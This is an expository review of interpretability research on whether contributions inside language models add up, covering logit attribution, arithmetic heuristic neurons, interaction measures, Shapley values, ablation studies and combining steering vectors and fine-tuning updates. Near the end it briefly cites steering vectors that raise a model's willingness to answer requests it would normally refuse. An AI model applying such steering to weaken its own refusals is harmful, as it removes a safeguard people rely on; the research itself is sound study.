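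They then tested the head that most strongly affected the memorized answer by multiplying its value vectors by a constant. A factor of −0.7, which reverses the head's contribution, switched 86 per cent of the memorized answers in the tuning set to the city in the prompt. Across all 62,992 pairings of a country with a wrong capital, scaling the head raised the share of answers that followed the prompt to 88 per cent and left 4 per cent memorized. Getting the model to give the memorized answer more often was harder. The experiment confirms that attribution can find an important head. It does not test whether the head's effect equals its calculated contribution, because they counted answers rather than comparing changes in the logits.

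### Four ways to recall a fact

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) give the most explicit argument that a language model works by addition. Their main model was Pythia-2.8b. They wrote prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and kept those for which the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, and usually the most likely. They report 106 prompts covering ten relations, including countries, capitals, sports and universities, although their counts for each relation add up to 93.

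An attention head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so they could also split each head's contribution by the words it came from. This separated what a head took from the subject ("The Colosseum") from what it took from the relation ("is in the country of"). They classed a head as a subject head if the subject's contribution was on average more than ten times the relation's, as a relation head if the reverse was true, and as mixed otherwise.

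| Mechanism | What it raises | Share of the correct answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the subject, whether or not the prompt asks for them | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many answers of the right type, such as countries | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both, with some preference for the correct answer | 27% |
| MLPs | Many answers of the right type | 30% |

The shares leave out several parts that lowered the logit. Most of the mechanisms could not answer the question alone. Some subject heads raise the logit of "basketball" whenever the prompt mentions Michael Jordan, even if it asks for his country. Relation heads raise the logits of a similar list of countries whatever the subject. But together, the heads can favor the right answer. If the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to those of "Italy", "Spain" and "France", then "Italy"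 gains 4, 2 more than each of the others.

Chughtai and colleagues also removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits. On the country prompts, this raised the loss by 250 per cent for subject heads, 710 per cent for relation heads, 375 per cent for mixed heads and 207 per cent for MLPs. The effects varied with the question, and removing the subject heads' contribution raised the loss on sports prompts by only 17 per cent. The team removed only direct contributions because later parts of the network tend to compensate when a whole mechanism is removed. The experiment therefore tests how much each term in the final sum matters, but not how the rest of the network would respond to losing the mechanism.

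Chughtai and colleagues measured each logit relative to the average over the vocabulary. This removes any constant that applies to every token but keeps a boost that all countries share. If they had measured only the "Italy" logit minus the "Spain" logit, the relation heads would have seemed nearly irrelevant, because they raise both.

"Summing Up the Facts" defines an additive mechanism as several parts that each raise the score of the correct answer, have different effects on other answers, and work better together than alone. Two identical attention heads would therefore not count. Wimsatt's linearity condition doesn't require the parts to differ, so two identical stones can both contribute to the mass of a heap.

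They illustrate the idea with a rule for deciding whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 12, −0.5 for 4 and −1.5 for 5, and a positive total means "yes". The circuits contribute to the total independently, but their effects on the answer depend on each other because neither can produce a "yes" alone.

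### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a similar sum in calculations such as "226 − 68 =". They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, and used numbers that each model represents as single tokens. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. From layer 16 onwards, the MLPs at that position produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

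Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a range of values for one of the numbers, to a remainder or to a pattern of digits. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such type. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics" (rules of thumb).

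Rough rules can give an exact answer if enough of them overlap. Suppose the correct answer is 158, and four neurons each add 2 to the logits of certain numbers. The first does this for numbers from 150 to 180, the second for numbers from 140 to 160, the third for even numbers, and the fourth for numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Together, they add 8 to the logit of 158 and at most 6 to that of any other number.

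To test this account, the team removed the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy on prompts that matched the type fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent, more than it fell on other prompts. The team then removed neurons from several heuristics that applied to a particular prompt, which reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

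We would expect these results if each neuron added a little to the correct answer's lead. But accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer leads, so the results do not show that the neurons' effects on the logit add up. The model's mistakes provide somewhat more direct evidence. Prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons' total contribution to the correct logit was slightly lower. Their total contribution therefore predicted success slightly better than the number of neurons did.

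Later work suggests that these neurons have similar functions in different contexts. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) presented the same calculations to three Llama models as symbols, Python code and word problems. Some neurons were important in all three formats. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in one format but not in another, the team copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent of those in multiplication. Using the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

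The shared neurons can carry useful information from one context to another. But the team copied them all at once, so the result does not show that each contributes independently. Some of them also lie in layers where the answer has already formed, so the copy may have just transferred that answer. The neurons' roles were similar across formats but not identical, and on average only 31 per cent fell into exactly the same heuristic types in all three.

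A sum of heuristics can also explain why a model goes wrong. One can decide whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m by comparing logarithms, which turn "number times unit" into a sum. In base 10, the logarithms of the numbers differ by about 1.96 in favour of 110 cm, and those of the units differ by 2 in favour of 1.2 m. The total is 1.96 − 2 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found that Qwen3-4B-Base uses a cruder rule than the correct one. For metric lengths that were nearly equal, a weighted sum of two cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76 per cent of the variance in the model's preferences. The true difference in length explained only 2 per cent. The model made most of its mistakes when the two cues conflicted and nearly balanced.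 The correct rule and the cruder one are both sums, so finding that contributions add does not show that a model uses the correct rule. A weighted sum fitted to a model's answers also doesn't identify the parts that produce them, though Sasaki and colleagues could shift the answers by changing activations along directions aligned with the two cues.

### What the sum holds fixed

An exact sum for one input need not predict what happens when a part is missing. The divisibility rule shows why if we build it into a single neuron that computes

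$$\mathrm{relu}(a + b - 1.5)$$

where relu returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. At a = b = 1, the output is 0.5. A small change in a or b changes the output by the same amount, so the local contributions are +1 from a, +1 from b and −1.5 from the constant. They add up to exactly 0.5.

| What the experimenter sets to zero | Output predicted by the sum | True output |
|---|---|---|
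| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a | −0.5 | 0 |
| b | −0.5 | 0 |
| Both | −1.5 | 0 |

Setting a to zero lowers the output by 0.5 rather than the predicted 1. Setting b to zero has the same effect, and so does setting both to zero. The separate effects add up to twice the joint effect, so the linearity condition fails even though the sum was exact. Interaction scores measure such discrepancies. The sum is reliable as long as the neuron stays active. For instance, if a falls only to 0.7, the predicted and true outputs are both 0.2.

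Direct logit attribution avoids this error by counting only what a part writes straight to the output, so it ignores the part's effects through later parts. If an early head only supplies information that a later MLP uses, its direct contribution may be zero, yet removing the head could make the model answer incorrectly.

Holding the normalization fixed can hide an effect even in the last step. For simplicity, suppose the stream has two entries and the model normalizes it by dividing by its length. One part writes (3, 0), another writes (0, 4), and the lead of "Paris" over "Lyon" is ten times the first entry after normalization. The length is 5, so the lead is 6. If we hold that length fixed, the second part's direct contribution is zero and the whole lead comes from the first part. But without the second part the length would be 3 and the lead would be 10, so the second part reduces the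 lead by 4.

Attention adds a further dependence, because a head multiplies each value vector by a weight that earlier parts help to set. Suppose the information at "France" would add 5 to the lead of "Paris" if a head gave it full weight. The head gives it a weight of 0.8 because an earlier part's output indicates that the question is about a capital. Without that part, the weight would be 0.2. If we hold the weight fixed at 0.8, we attribute a contribution of 4 to "France" and none of it to the earlier part, even though removing the earlier part would reduce the contribution to 1.

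Chughtai and colleagues found a few heads like this in Pythia-2.8b. One attended more to the subject when the prompt called for a country or city. They considered this mechanism relatively unimportant on their prompts, but they found a different dependence in the larger Pythia-6.9B. A relation head in that model raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, although it attended only to the words of the relation. When the researchers blocked attention from those words to the subject, the head raised the same list of sports for every player. The head had therefore relied on earlier heads for information about the subject, so although its contribution was a separate term in the final sum, the size of that term depended on other parts of the model.

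Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, extend this accounting to the steps before the output. Researchers replace a model's MLPs with learned features and calculate how much each active feature adds to the input of later ones on a particular prompt. Error terms account for whatever the features don't reproduce. Researchers also freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values for that prompt so that the contributions add up. The graph can therefore show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to one word instead of another. It also omits features that were inactive on the prompt but would become active if another feature were absent. Freezing these quantities is reasonable for describing how the model computed one answer, but predicting the effect of a change requires running the altered model with nothing frozen.

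### Levins's two fitness functions

Wimsatt's warning against judging aggregativity by the form of an equation has the same basis. He illustrates it with two formulas from Levins for an organism's fitness in a mixture of environments. Let $p_i$ be the share of environment i in the mixture, and $W_i$ the fitness the organism would have if it lived only there. The two formulas are

$$W_{\text{fine}} = \sum_i p_i W_i \qquad\qquad W_{\text{coarse}} = \prod_i W_i^{\,p_i}$$

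The first formula is a weighted average and applies to an organism that experiences the mixture as a blend, while the second is a product and applies to an organism that must survive each environment in turn. If two environments have equal shares and the organism's fitness would be 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, the first formula gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.3.

Both equations look aggregative, since neither depends on the order of the environments and the product becomes a sum if we take logarithms. But the way the environments are arranged can determine which equation applies. Wimsatt imagines a checkerboard on which the air is at 0°C above half the squares and 50°C above the rest. A fruit fly could not survive for long at either temperature, but the average of 25°C suits it. If the squares are 10 millimetres wide, the fly crosses them too fast to heat up or cool down much, so its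 survival depends on the average. If they are 10 metres wide, it may die before it reaches the next square. A water buffalo could still cross the larger squares safely because it heats and cools far more slowly.

Grouping the small squares into large hot ones and large cold ones would change the fly's fitness without changing the share of either temperature. Fitness therefore fails the intersubstitution and reaggregation conditions. Each formula appears to meet them only because its derivation assumed a particular range of patch sizes, an assumption missing from the finished equation.

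The sum for the relu neuron has a similar hidden assumption. At a = b = 1, the correct local formula is a + b − 1.5. At a = 0 and b = 1, the neuron is inactive, so the formula is 0. Both formulas are linear and exact for their own inputs, but neither holds for every input. In a transformer, the normalization factor, the attention weights and the set of active neurons can all change with the input, and the contributions change with them.

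### A sum over neurons and a product over inputs

As with genes and chromosomes, the verdict also depends on what we count as the parts. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113 (100 + 20 gives 7). They left out layer normalization, so there is no σ to hold fixed. The logits were approximately a linear function of the outputs of the MLP's 512 neurons, so if we count the neurons as the parts, each logit is close to a plain sum.

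The network treats the numbers as positions on a circle, like hours on a clock, and adds them by rotation. It does this at five frequencies, $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ for five values of k. For numbers a and b, the logit of a possible answer c is roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a + b - c)\big)$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are constants. All five cosines reach their maximum when c is the correct answer. For other values of c they are out of step and partly cancel. This formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

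To calculate these cosines, the network has to combine the two inputs by multiplication, because

$$\cos(a + b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

A clock shows what this means for additivity. Let a and b be numbers of hours, and let the output be the height of the hour hand's tip a + b hours after twelve o'clock, on a scale from −1 at six to 1 at twelve. When a and b are both 0, the height is 1. Changing either one alone to 6 lowers the height by 2, to −1. If the effects added, changing both would lower it by 4, but the hand returns to twelve and the height is still 1. The linearity condition therefore fails badly when the two inputs are taken as the parts.

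A sum over neurons can produce a product of inputs because each neuron is non-linear. In a simplified case, one neuron squares u + v, another squares u − v, and the output is a quarter of the difference:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big[(u + v)^2 - (u - v)^2\big] = uv$$

With u = 3 and v = 2, the neurons compute 25 and 1, and the output is 6. Deleting either neuron removes exactly its contribution to the output, 6.25 or −0.25. But setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero, so the effects of removing the inputs one at a time add up to 12, twice the output.

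The neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network use ReLU instead of squares, and two of its four attention heads also compute approximate products. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the original analysis identified what the MLP computes but not how. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) avoids this gap by using a simpler network whose weights can be derived analytically. In that network too, the contributions are waves that reinforce one another at the correct answer.

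Whether the two inputs contribute independently again depends on the scale of measurement. They would if we recorded the angle of the clock hand instead of its height and ignored full turns. But the transformer outputs logits, which depend on the cosine of the angle.

Larger models trained on ordinary text also seem to add by rotation. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and combine them with a clock-like algorithm. This account differs from the view that models use a loose collection of heuristics mainly in how much organization connects the neurons. A neuron that is active for every fifth sum could fit either account, as a rule about remainders or as one component of a rotation.

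In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found evidence of considerable organization in how Llama-3.1-8B does addition. When asked what month is six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. In one layer, 28 neurons, or 0.2 per cent of the layer's total, do much of the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Removing them reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

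The 28 neurons form groups whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. Within a group, the neurons' output vectors add up to a vector whose angle encodes the sum's position in that cycle. The group with a period of 2 has only two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums. Without them, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

Each neuron, though, multiplies its inputs. Unlike a GPT-2 neuron, a Llama neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one through a non-linear function and multiplies the result by the other. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, one weighted sum responds to the starting point and the other to the number of steps to add in about 17 of the 28 neurons. On plain addition, both weighted sums respond to both numbers in all 28 neurons.

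## Measuring interactions between parts

An exact sum of contributions can mispredict what happens when parts are missing, because the size of one contribution may depend on the other parts. To measure this dependence for two parts, A and B, an experimenter runs the network in four ways: with both parts, with only A, with only B and with neither. If v is the score for the behaviour, the interaction is

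$$I(A,B) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

where ∅ stands for neither part. The formula takes the effect of adding A when B is present, v(AB) − v(B), and subtracts the effect of adding A when B is absent, v(A) − v(∅). Wimsatt's linearity condition requires the two effects to be equal, which makes the interaction zero.

### AND, OR and a sum

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both parts are present, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. The table compares them with a sum in which each part adds 0.5.

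| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction | Losses from removing A and B separately | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1 |

Removing one part at a time gives the right total only for the sum. In the AND gate, removing either part lowers the output by 1, so the separate losses add up to 2, although removing both lowers it by only 1. In the OR gate, removing either part leaves the output unchanged, so both parts look useless, although removing both lowers it by 1.

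Some researchers instead take the loss from removing both parts and subtract the losses from removing each part alone. For two parts, this gives the same number with the opposite sign. In the earlier example, ablating two heads together lowered the logit of "Paris" by 3 more than the separate ablations combined, so their interaction is −3 by the formula above. As in the OR gate, each head partly compensates when the other is removed. The figures below use the formula's sign, so a positive interaction means that each part adds more when the other is present, which is related to what information theorists call synergy.

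### The scale and the baseline

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.01 without either part, 0.1 with either one alone and 1.0 with both. The interaction is 1.0 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.81, close to that of an AND gate. If we take base-10 logarithms of the probabilities, the four scores become −2, −1, −1 and 0, and the interaction is zero. Each part multiplies the probability by ten whether or not the other is present, just as each amplifier in Wimsatt's chain multiplies the signal.

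If each part raises the score both with and without the other, some increasing rescaling of the score will make that one interaction zero. No increasing rescaling can remove the interaction in an AND gate, where A makes a difference only if B is present, or an interaction in which A raises the score when B is present and lowers it when B is absent. These two kinds of interaction are therefore the strongest evidence against linearity. For other interactions, the experimenter should choose a scale in advance and use it for every pair of parts, because a scale that removes one pair's interaction may not remove another's.

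The result also depends on the baseline, meaning what the network receives in place of an absent part's output. Suppose A sends 3, B sends 2, and a later part multiplies them to produce 6. If both baselines are zero, the product is zero unless both parts are present, and the interaction is 6. If each baseline is the part's average output over many texts, say 2 for A and 1 for B, the interaction is 6 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Whatever the baselines, the interaction in this example equals the difference between A's output and its baseline multiplied by the same difference for B.

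*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for transformers. It considers the interaction between one part and everything that bypasses it, using a second prompt as the baseline. If the later computation is smooth, the interaction is at most the product of how far the part's output moves between the prompts, how far the bypassing signals move, and the greatest curvature of the later computation. The interaction is zero if the later computation is a straight-line function over the relevant range.

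Their experiments show how much the choice of second prompt matters. In a task called indirect object identification, the model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". One way to score an attention head is to run the model on this prompt but give the head its output from the second prompt. Another is to run the model on the second prompt and restore only that head's original output. The two scores differ by exactly the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. When the second prompt swapped the names, the two methods ranked the heads of GPT-2 small similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. When it used three different names, so that none was repeated, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15.

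### More than two parts

For three parts, the same alternating pattern of additions and subtractions isolates whatever the single parts and the pairs leave unexplained:

$$I(ABC) = v(ABC) - v(AB) - v(AC) - v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) - v(\varnothing)$$

For any set of parts S, the general formula is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

where |S| is the number of parts in S. This quantity is the Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, who used it to divide the gains from cooperation among players in a game. As *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) notes, the dividends of all the non-empty sets add up to the score with every part present minus the score with none.

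A three-way AND gate has a single non-zero dividend, +1 for all three parts together. A three-way OR gate has seven: +1 for each part, −1 for each pair and +1 for the three together, which add up to 1. If the experimenter instead starts with the whole network and records the losses from removing parts, the OR gate has one non-zero term and the AND gate has seven. The number of interactions in a network therefore depends partly on whether the experimenter measures them by adding parts or by removing them.

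The OR gate also shows why testing pairs may not be enough. If three heads can each supply the answer alone, removing any one or two of them does not change the answer. An experimenter who starts with the intact model and ablates every pair would find no effects and no interactions, and might conclude that none of the heads matters.

The Shapley value is a popular summary that gives each part a single number, the average amount by which adding that part raises the score across all possible orders of adding the parts. In the AND gate, adding the second part raises the score by 1, while in the OR gate adding the first part does. Each part comes first in half the orders, so both parts get 0.5 in either gate. They also get 0.5 in the plain sum, so the Shapley values are identical in all three cases even though the interactions are +1, −1 and 0.

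The reason, as *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) explains, is that the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the parts involved:

$$\phi_A = \sum_{S \ni A} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

In the OR gate, part A gets its own dividend of 1 plus half of the pair's −1. The values always add up to the total, so they are convenient for dividing credit, but they do not determine the interactions.

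### Searching a large number of subsets

A system with n parts has $2^n$ subsets, and calculating every dividend requires a score for each subset. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so scoring all 4,096 subsets of them is feasible. Scoring all 10,296 pairs of its 144 attention heads is also feasible, but the heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. Any practical method must therefore assume that most interactions are negligible.

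Some evidence supports this assumption when the parts are pieces of the input, such as words or image patches. Much of it comes from a group led by the computer scientist Quanshi Zhang. In *HarsanyiNet* (2023), the group calculated all $2^n$ dividends for trained networks on small inputs and found that only a few were large. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) gives a mathematical proof that well-trained networks usually have this property.

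*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this sparsity to analyse much longer inputs. The method masks selected sets of words, records the model's output each time, and uses a technique from error-correcting codes to work out which few interactions could have produced the results. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies the pair as a double negative. SPEX can handle inputs with about 1,000 parts, compared with about 20 for earlier methods that measure interactions. It predicted the output for masked texts up to 20 per cent better than methods that score each part alone.

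SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 inputs and interactions of up to five. This is far fewer than the 75 million possible sets of five, but too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number about tenfold by using the fact that large interactions tend to be nested. When the team dropped one member from a set with a large interaction, the smaller set's interaction was also among the largest more than 80 per cent of the time, on average. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so the team trained a collection of them to approximate the model and read the interactions off the trees. About 200 terms were enough to describe the model's response to a film review or a captioned image.

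The method may miss interactions that are not nested, such as the one in an exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two parts is present. Both methods average each part's effect over the presence and absence of the other parts, and by that measure neither part of this gate has any effect alone.

The tests in these studies also favour interactions among only a few words. They check predictions on random masks, which hide about half the words. An effect that needs ten particular words to be present would appear in only about 1 in 1,000 such masks, so a method could miss it and still score well.

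Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They set the outputs of random subsets of heads to zero and measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history, testing separately three layers near the start, three in the middle and three at the end. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for much more of the variation in accuracy in the later layers than in the earlier ones. Choosing which heads to keep on the basis of interactions also gave better accuracy than using a purely additive estimate. Heads in the same layer all read the same residual stream and do not receive one another's output, so their interactions must arise in later computation or from the threshold in the accuracy score. Repeating the test with logits instead of accuracy would help separate these two sources.

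Some questions about a network remain hard even if every interaction involves only a few inputs. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of inputs that, when held fixed, guarantees a prediction however the other inputs vary within a given range. When each input contributes separately, one can work out how far each could lower the score and then fix those that could lower it most. The number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, although each check can be difficult. Refaeli and colleagues prove that once interactions are allowed, even with a constant limit on how many inputs each involves, the worst case is as hard as for unrestricted networks and, under standard assumptions, requires exponentially many checks.

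The difficulty comes from inputs that take part in several interactions. In one of the team's examples, the score is the sum of two terms that share an input. When the shared input is 0, the terms are −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they are 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the prediction stays the same. But adding the worst case of each term gives −4, which wrongly suggests that the prediction could change. The team found two ways to make the search practical. One is to accept this cautious calculation, which may give a larger set than necessary, and the other is to use models whose interactions overlap very little.

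### Heads removed together

Indirect object identification has become a standard test case for interactions inside a language model. Researchers traced GPT-2 small's behaviour on this task to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three of these, the name movers, help write the correct name, and eight others serve as backups.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name, which was 2.57 in the intact model. Ablating the three name movers changed this difference by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the heads' separate effects. The interaction is negative overall, as in an OR gate.

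Testing single heads in the intact model cannot reliably find such backups, because a perfectly dormant backup looks the same as a head that does nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed. They prove that the difference is the sum of all the interactions, of every order, between that head and the removed heads. This takes two runs for each candidate head, plus two shared runs, however many heads the experimenter removes.

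Ranking heads by how much their effects grew placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When the team instead began by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. The method requires the experimenter to know the first set of heads. Because it adds up all the interactions, positive and negative ones may cancel.

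Vaidvanathan and colleagues found both negative and positive interactions in the same circuit. When they replaced the output of one name mover with its output from the prompt with three different names, the lead fell by only 0.29. When they restored only that head's original output in a run on the prompt with three different names, the lead rose by 2.58. The interaction between this head and the rest of the model is therefore about −2.3. Heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Restoring one of them alone did almost nothing because later heads must use what it detects. Interactions were positive, from 0.004 to 0.503, for all 36 pairs of one such early head and one later head that relies on this information.

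They also ablated whole groups of heads. Removing the 26 circuit heads lowered the lead by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44. These outside heads help when the circuit is present, but when it is absent they shift the lead towards the wrong name by about 1.08. The interaction between the two groups is +2.52, and no change of scale could remove it, because the effect of the outside heads changes direction.

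The two studies seem to disagree about the backups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups most similar to the name movers hardly interacted with them, and the interaction values were no larger than 0.02. Some of the other backups became more important when the name movers were missing, and the effect of one rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The choice of baseline may explain some of the disagreement. Gong and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced them with outputs from another prompt.

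Interactions between heads and MLPs have received less attention. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports three cases from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in which the interaction between a head and an MLP ranged from 7 to 33 per cent of the combined size of their separate effects. Three cases are too few to establish what is typical.

Hand-designed transformers behave differently from trained ones. Tracr, a program that converts human-written code into transformer weights, gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested 129 such transformers and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. Researchers often use these models to check their methods, which may therefore work better on them than on trained networks. In Levins's terms, these hand-designed transformers are composed systems in which an engineer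 has kept the components separate.

### Layers removed together

The most complete measurements are of interactions between layers. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) divided four language models into groups of two neighbouring layers (one model had 14 groups and the largest had 20). The researchers removed every set of up to six groups, or up to four in the largest model, and measured the increase in loss. They did this with and without a repair step, for a total of about 53,000 altered models.

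The table shows the average gap between the actual increase in loss and the sum of the increases from removing each group alone, as a share of the average actual increase.

| Model | Two groups removed | Most groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21% | 50% (six groups) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 31% (six groups) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 25% (six groups) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11% | 22% (four groups) |

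The separate effects thus predict the effect of removing two groups from Llama fairly well, but predict the effect of removing six from the smaller Qwen model poorly.

Two kinds of interaction contribute to these gaps. In each model, three to five groups were critical, meaning that removing one of them more than doubled perplexity. Removing two critical groups did much less damage than expected from their separate effects, because the loss levels off once the model has failed. This looks like an AND gate, but it may only reflect that leveling off. Among the other groups, removing two that were close together did more damage than expected from their separate effects, as in an OR gate. This interaction faded with distance and was close to zero for groups more than about ten layers apart.

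When the team removed three groups, interactions between pairs explained only 52 to 76 per cent of the gap, and larger sets mattered more as more groups were removed. A prediction that ignores these larger sets can fail badly. Suppose that removing any one of three critical groups raises the loss by 6, and removing any two raises it by 7. Removing a pair then raises the loss by 5 less than the sum of the two separate effects, so a calculation from single groups and pairs predicts that removing all three will raise the loss by 18 − 15 = 3, less than removing one. When Su and colleagues used such a calculation to choose which groups to remove, the result was between 189 and 226,000 times worse than the best choice.

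They also tested several explanations for the interaction between nearby layers. Deletion might push the residual stream outside its normal range, so they replaced each deleted layer with its average update. The interaction between neighbours rose from 0.38 to 0.55 instead of disappearing. The scale of the loss was not the whole cause either, because the joint changes in the logits also differed from the sum of the separate changes by 50 to 70 per cent. In two of the models, but not in Gemma, the interaction was stronger between layers that computed similar things, even after allowing for distance.

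For each unbroken run of removed layers, the team fitted a single linear map to reproduce what the run had done. This better substitute cut the share of the damage due to interaction by between a fifth and a half. It also changed which layers were best to remove. The best choice of four or more groups always consisted of two or three separate runs without the map, but a single block or a block and one more run with it. The interaction between two layers therefore depends partly on what the experimenter puts in their place.

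### Adding steering directions and fine-tuning updates

Researchers can also test whether two additions to a trained model combine independently. One kind of addition is steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it runs, for example to shorten its answers or change their language.

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) tests in four models from two families whether one can simply add two such vectors. The attributes were language, conciseness and willingness to answer requests that the model would normally refuse. Addition worked reliably when the two vectors were nearly at right angles, as with language and willingness, and less well when they pointed in more similar directions, as with language and conciseness in later layers. The layer and the strength of each vector also mattered. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages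 and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which adding several vectors at the same layer could be destructive, while using separate layers worked better.

When vectors with similar directions interact, the cause must be the non-linear response of the rest of the network, because the effects of any two vectors would add up if that response were linear. Two vectors of length 4 together move the residual stream by about 5.7 if they are at right angles, and by about 6.9 if they are 60 degrees apart. The larger move may push the stream further from the values that later layers were trained on.

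Another method is to combine weight changes from different tasks. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a particular task, and subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives an update called a task vector. Researchers can add several task vectors to the original model to try to combine the skills. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that in a 2023 study of image classifiers, models with two task vectors kept 98.9 per cent of the specialized models' performance, while those with all eight kept 91.2 per cent.

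Combining two updates can reduce performance even when they don't interact. Suppose an update for French lowers the logit of the correct answer to a sum by 1, whether or not an update for mathematics is present. The interaction is zero, but the combined model is still worse at mathematics than a model with only the mathematics update. This distinction matters for linearized networks, which replace a model with its first-order approximation around the original weights, because the combined effect of two updates on their output is always the sum of the separate effects. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports that task vectors combine better in linearized networks, but that some interference remains.

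Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured how fine-tuning updates interact. They fine-tuned language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as code, mathematics and safety, and added the updates in pairs at various strengths. If the updates did not interact on the logit scale, the combined model's logits would equal the logits with the first update alone, plus those with the second alone, minus those of the original model. They converted these predicted logits to probabilities and measured how far they were from the combined model's actual probabilities. They then divided this gap by the distance between the combined model and the original.

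| Added to an update for code | Interaction, relative to the total change |
|---|---|
| A random direction of the same size | 0.4% |
| An update for mathematics | 2.5% |
| An update for safety | 8.5% |
| Another update for code | 9.3% |

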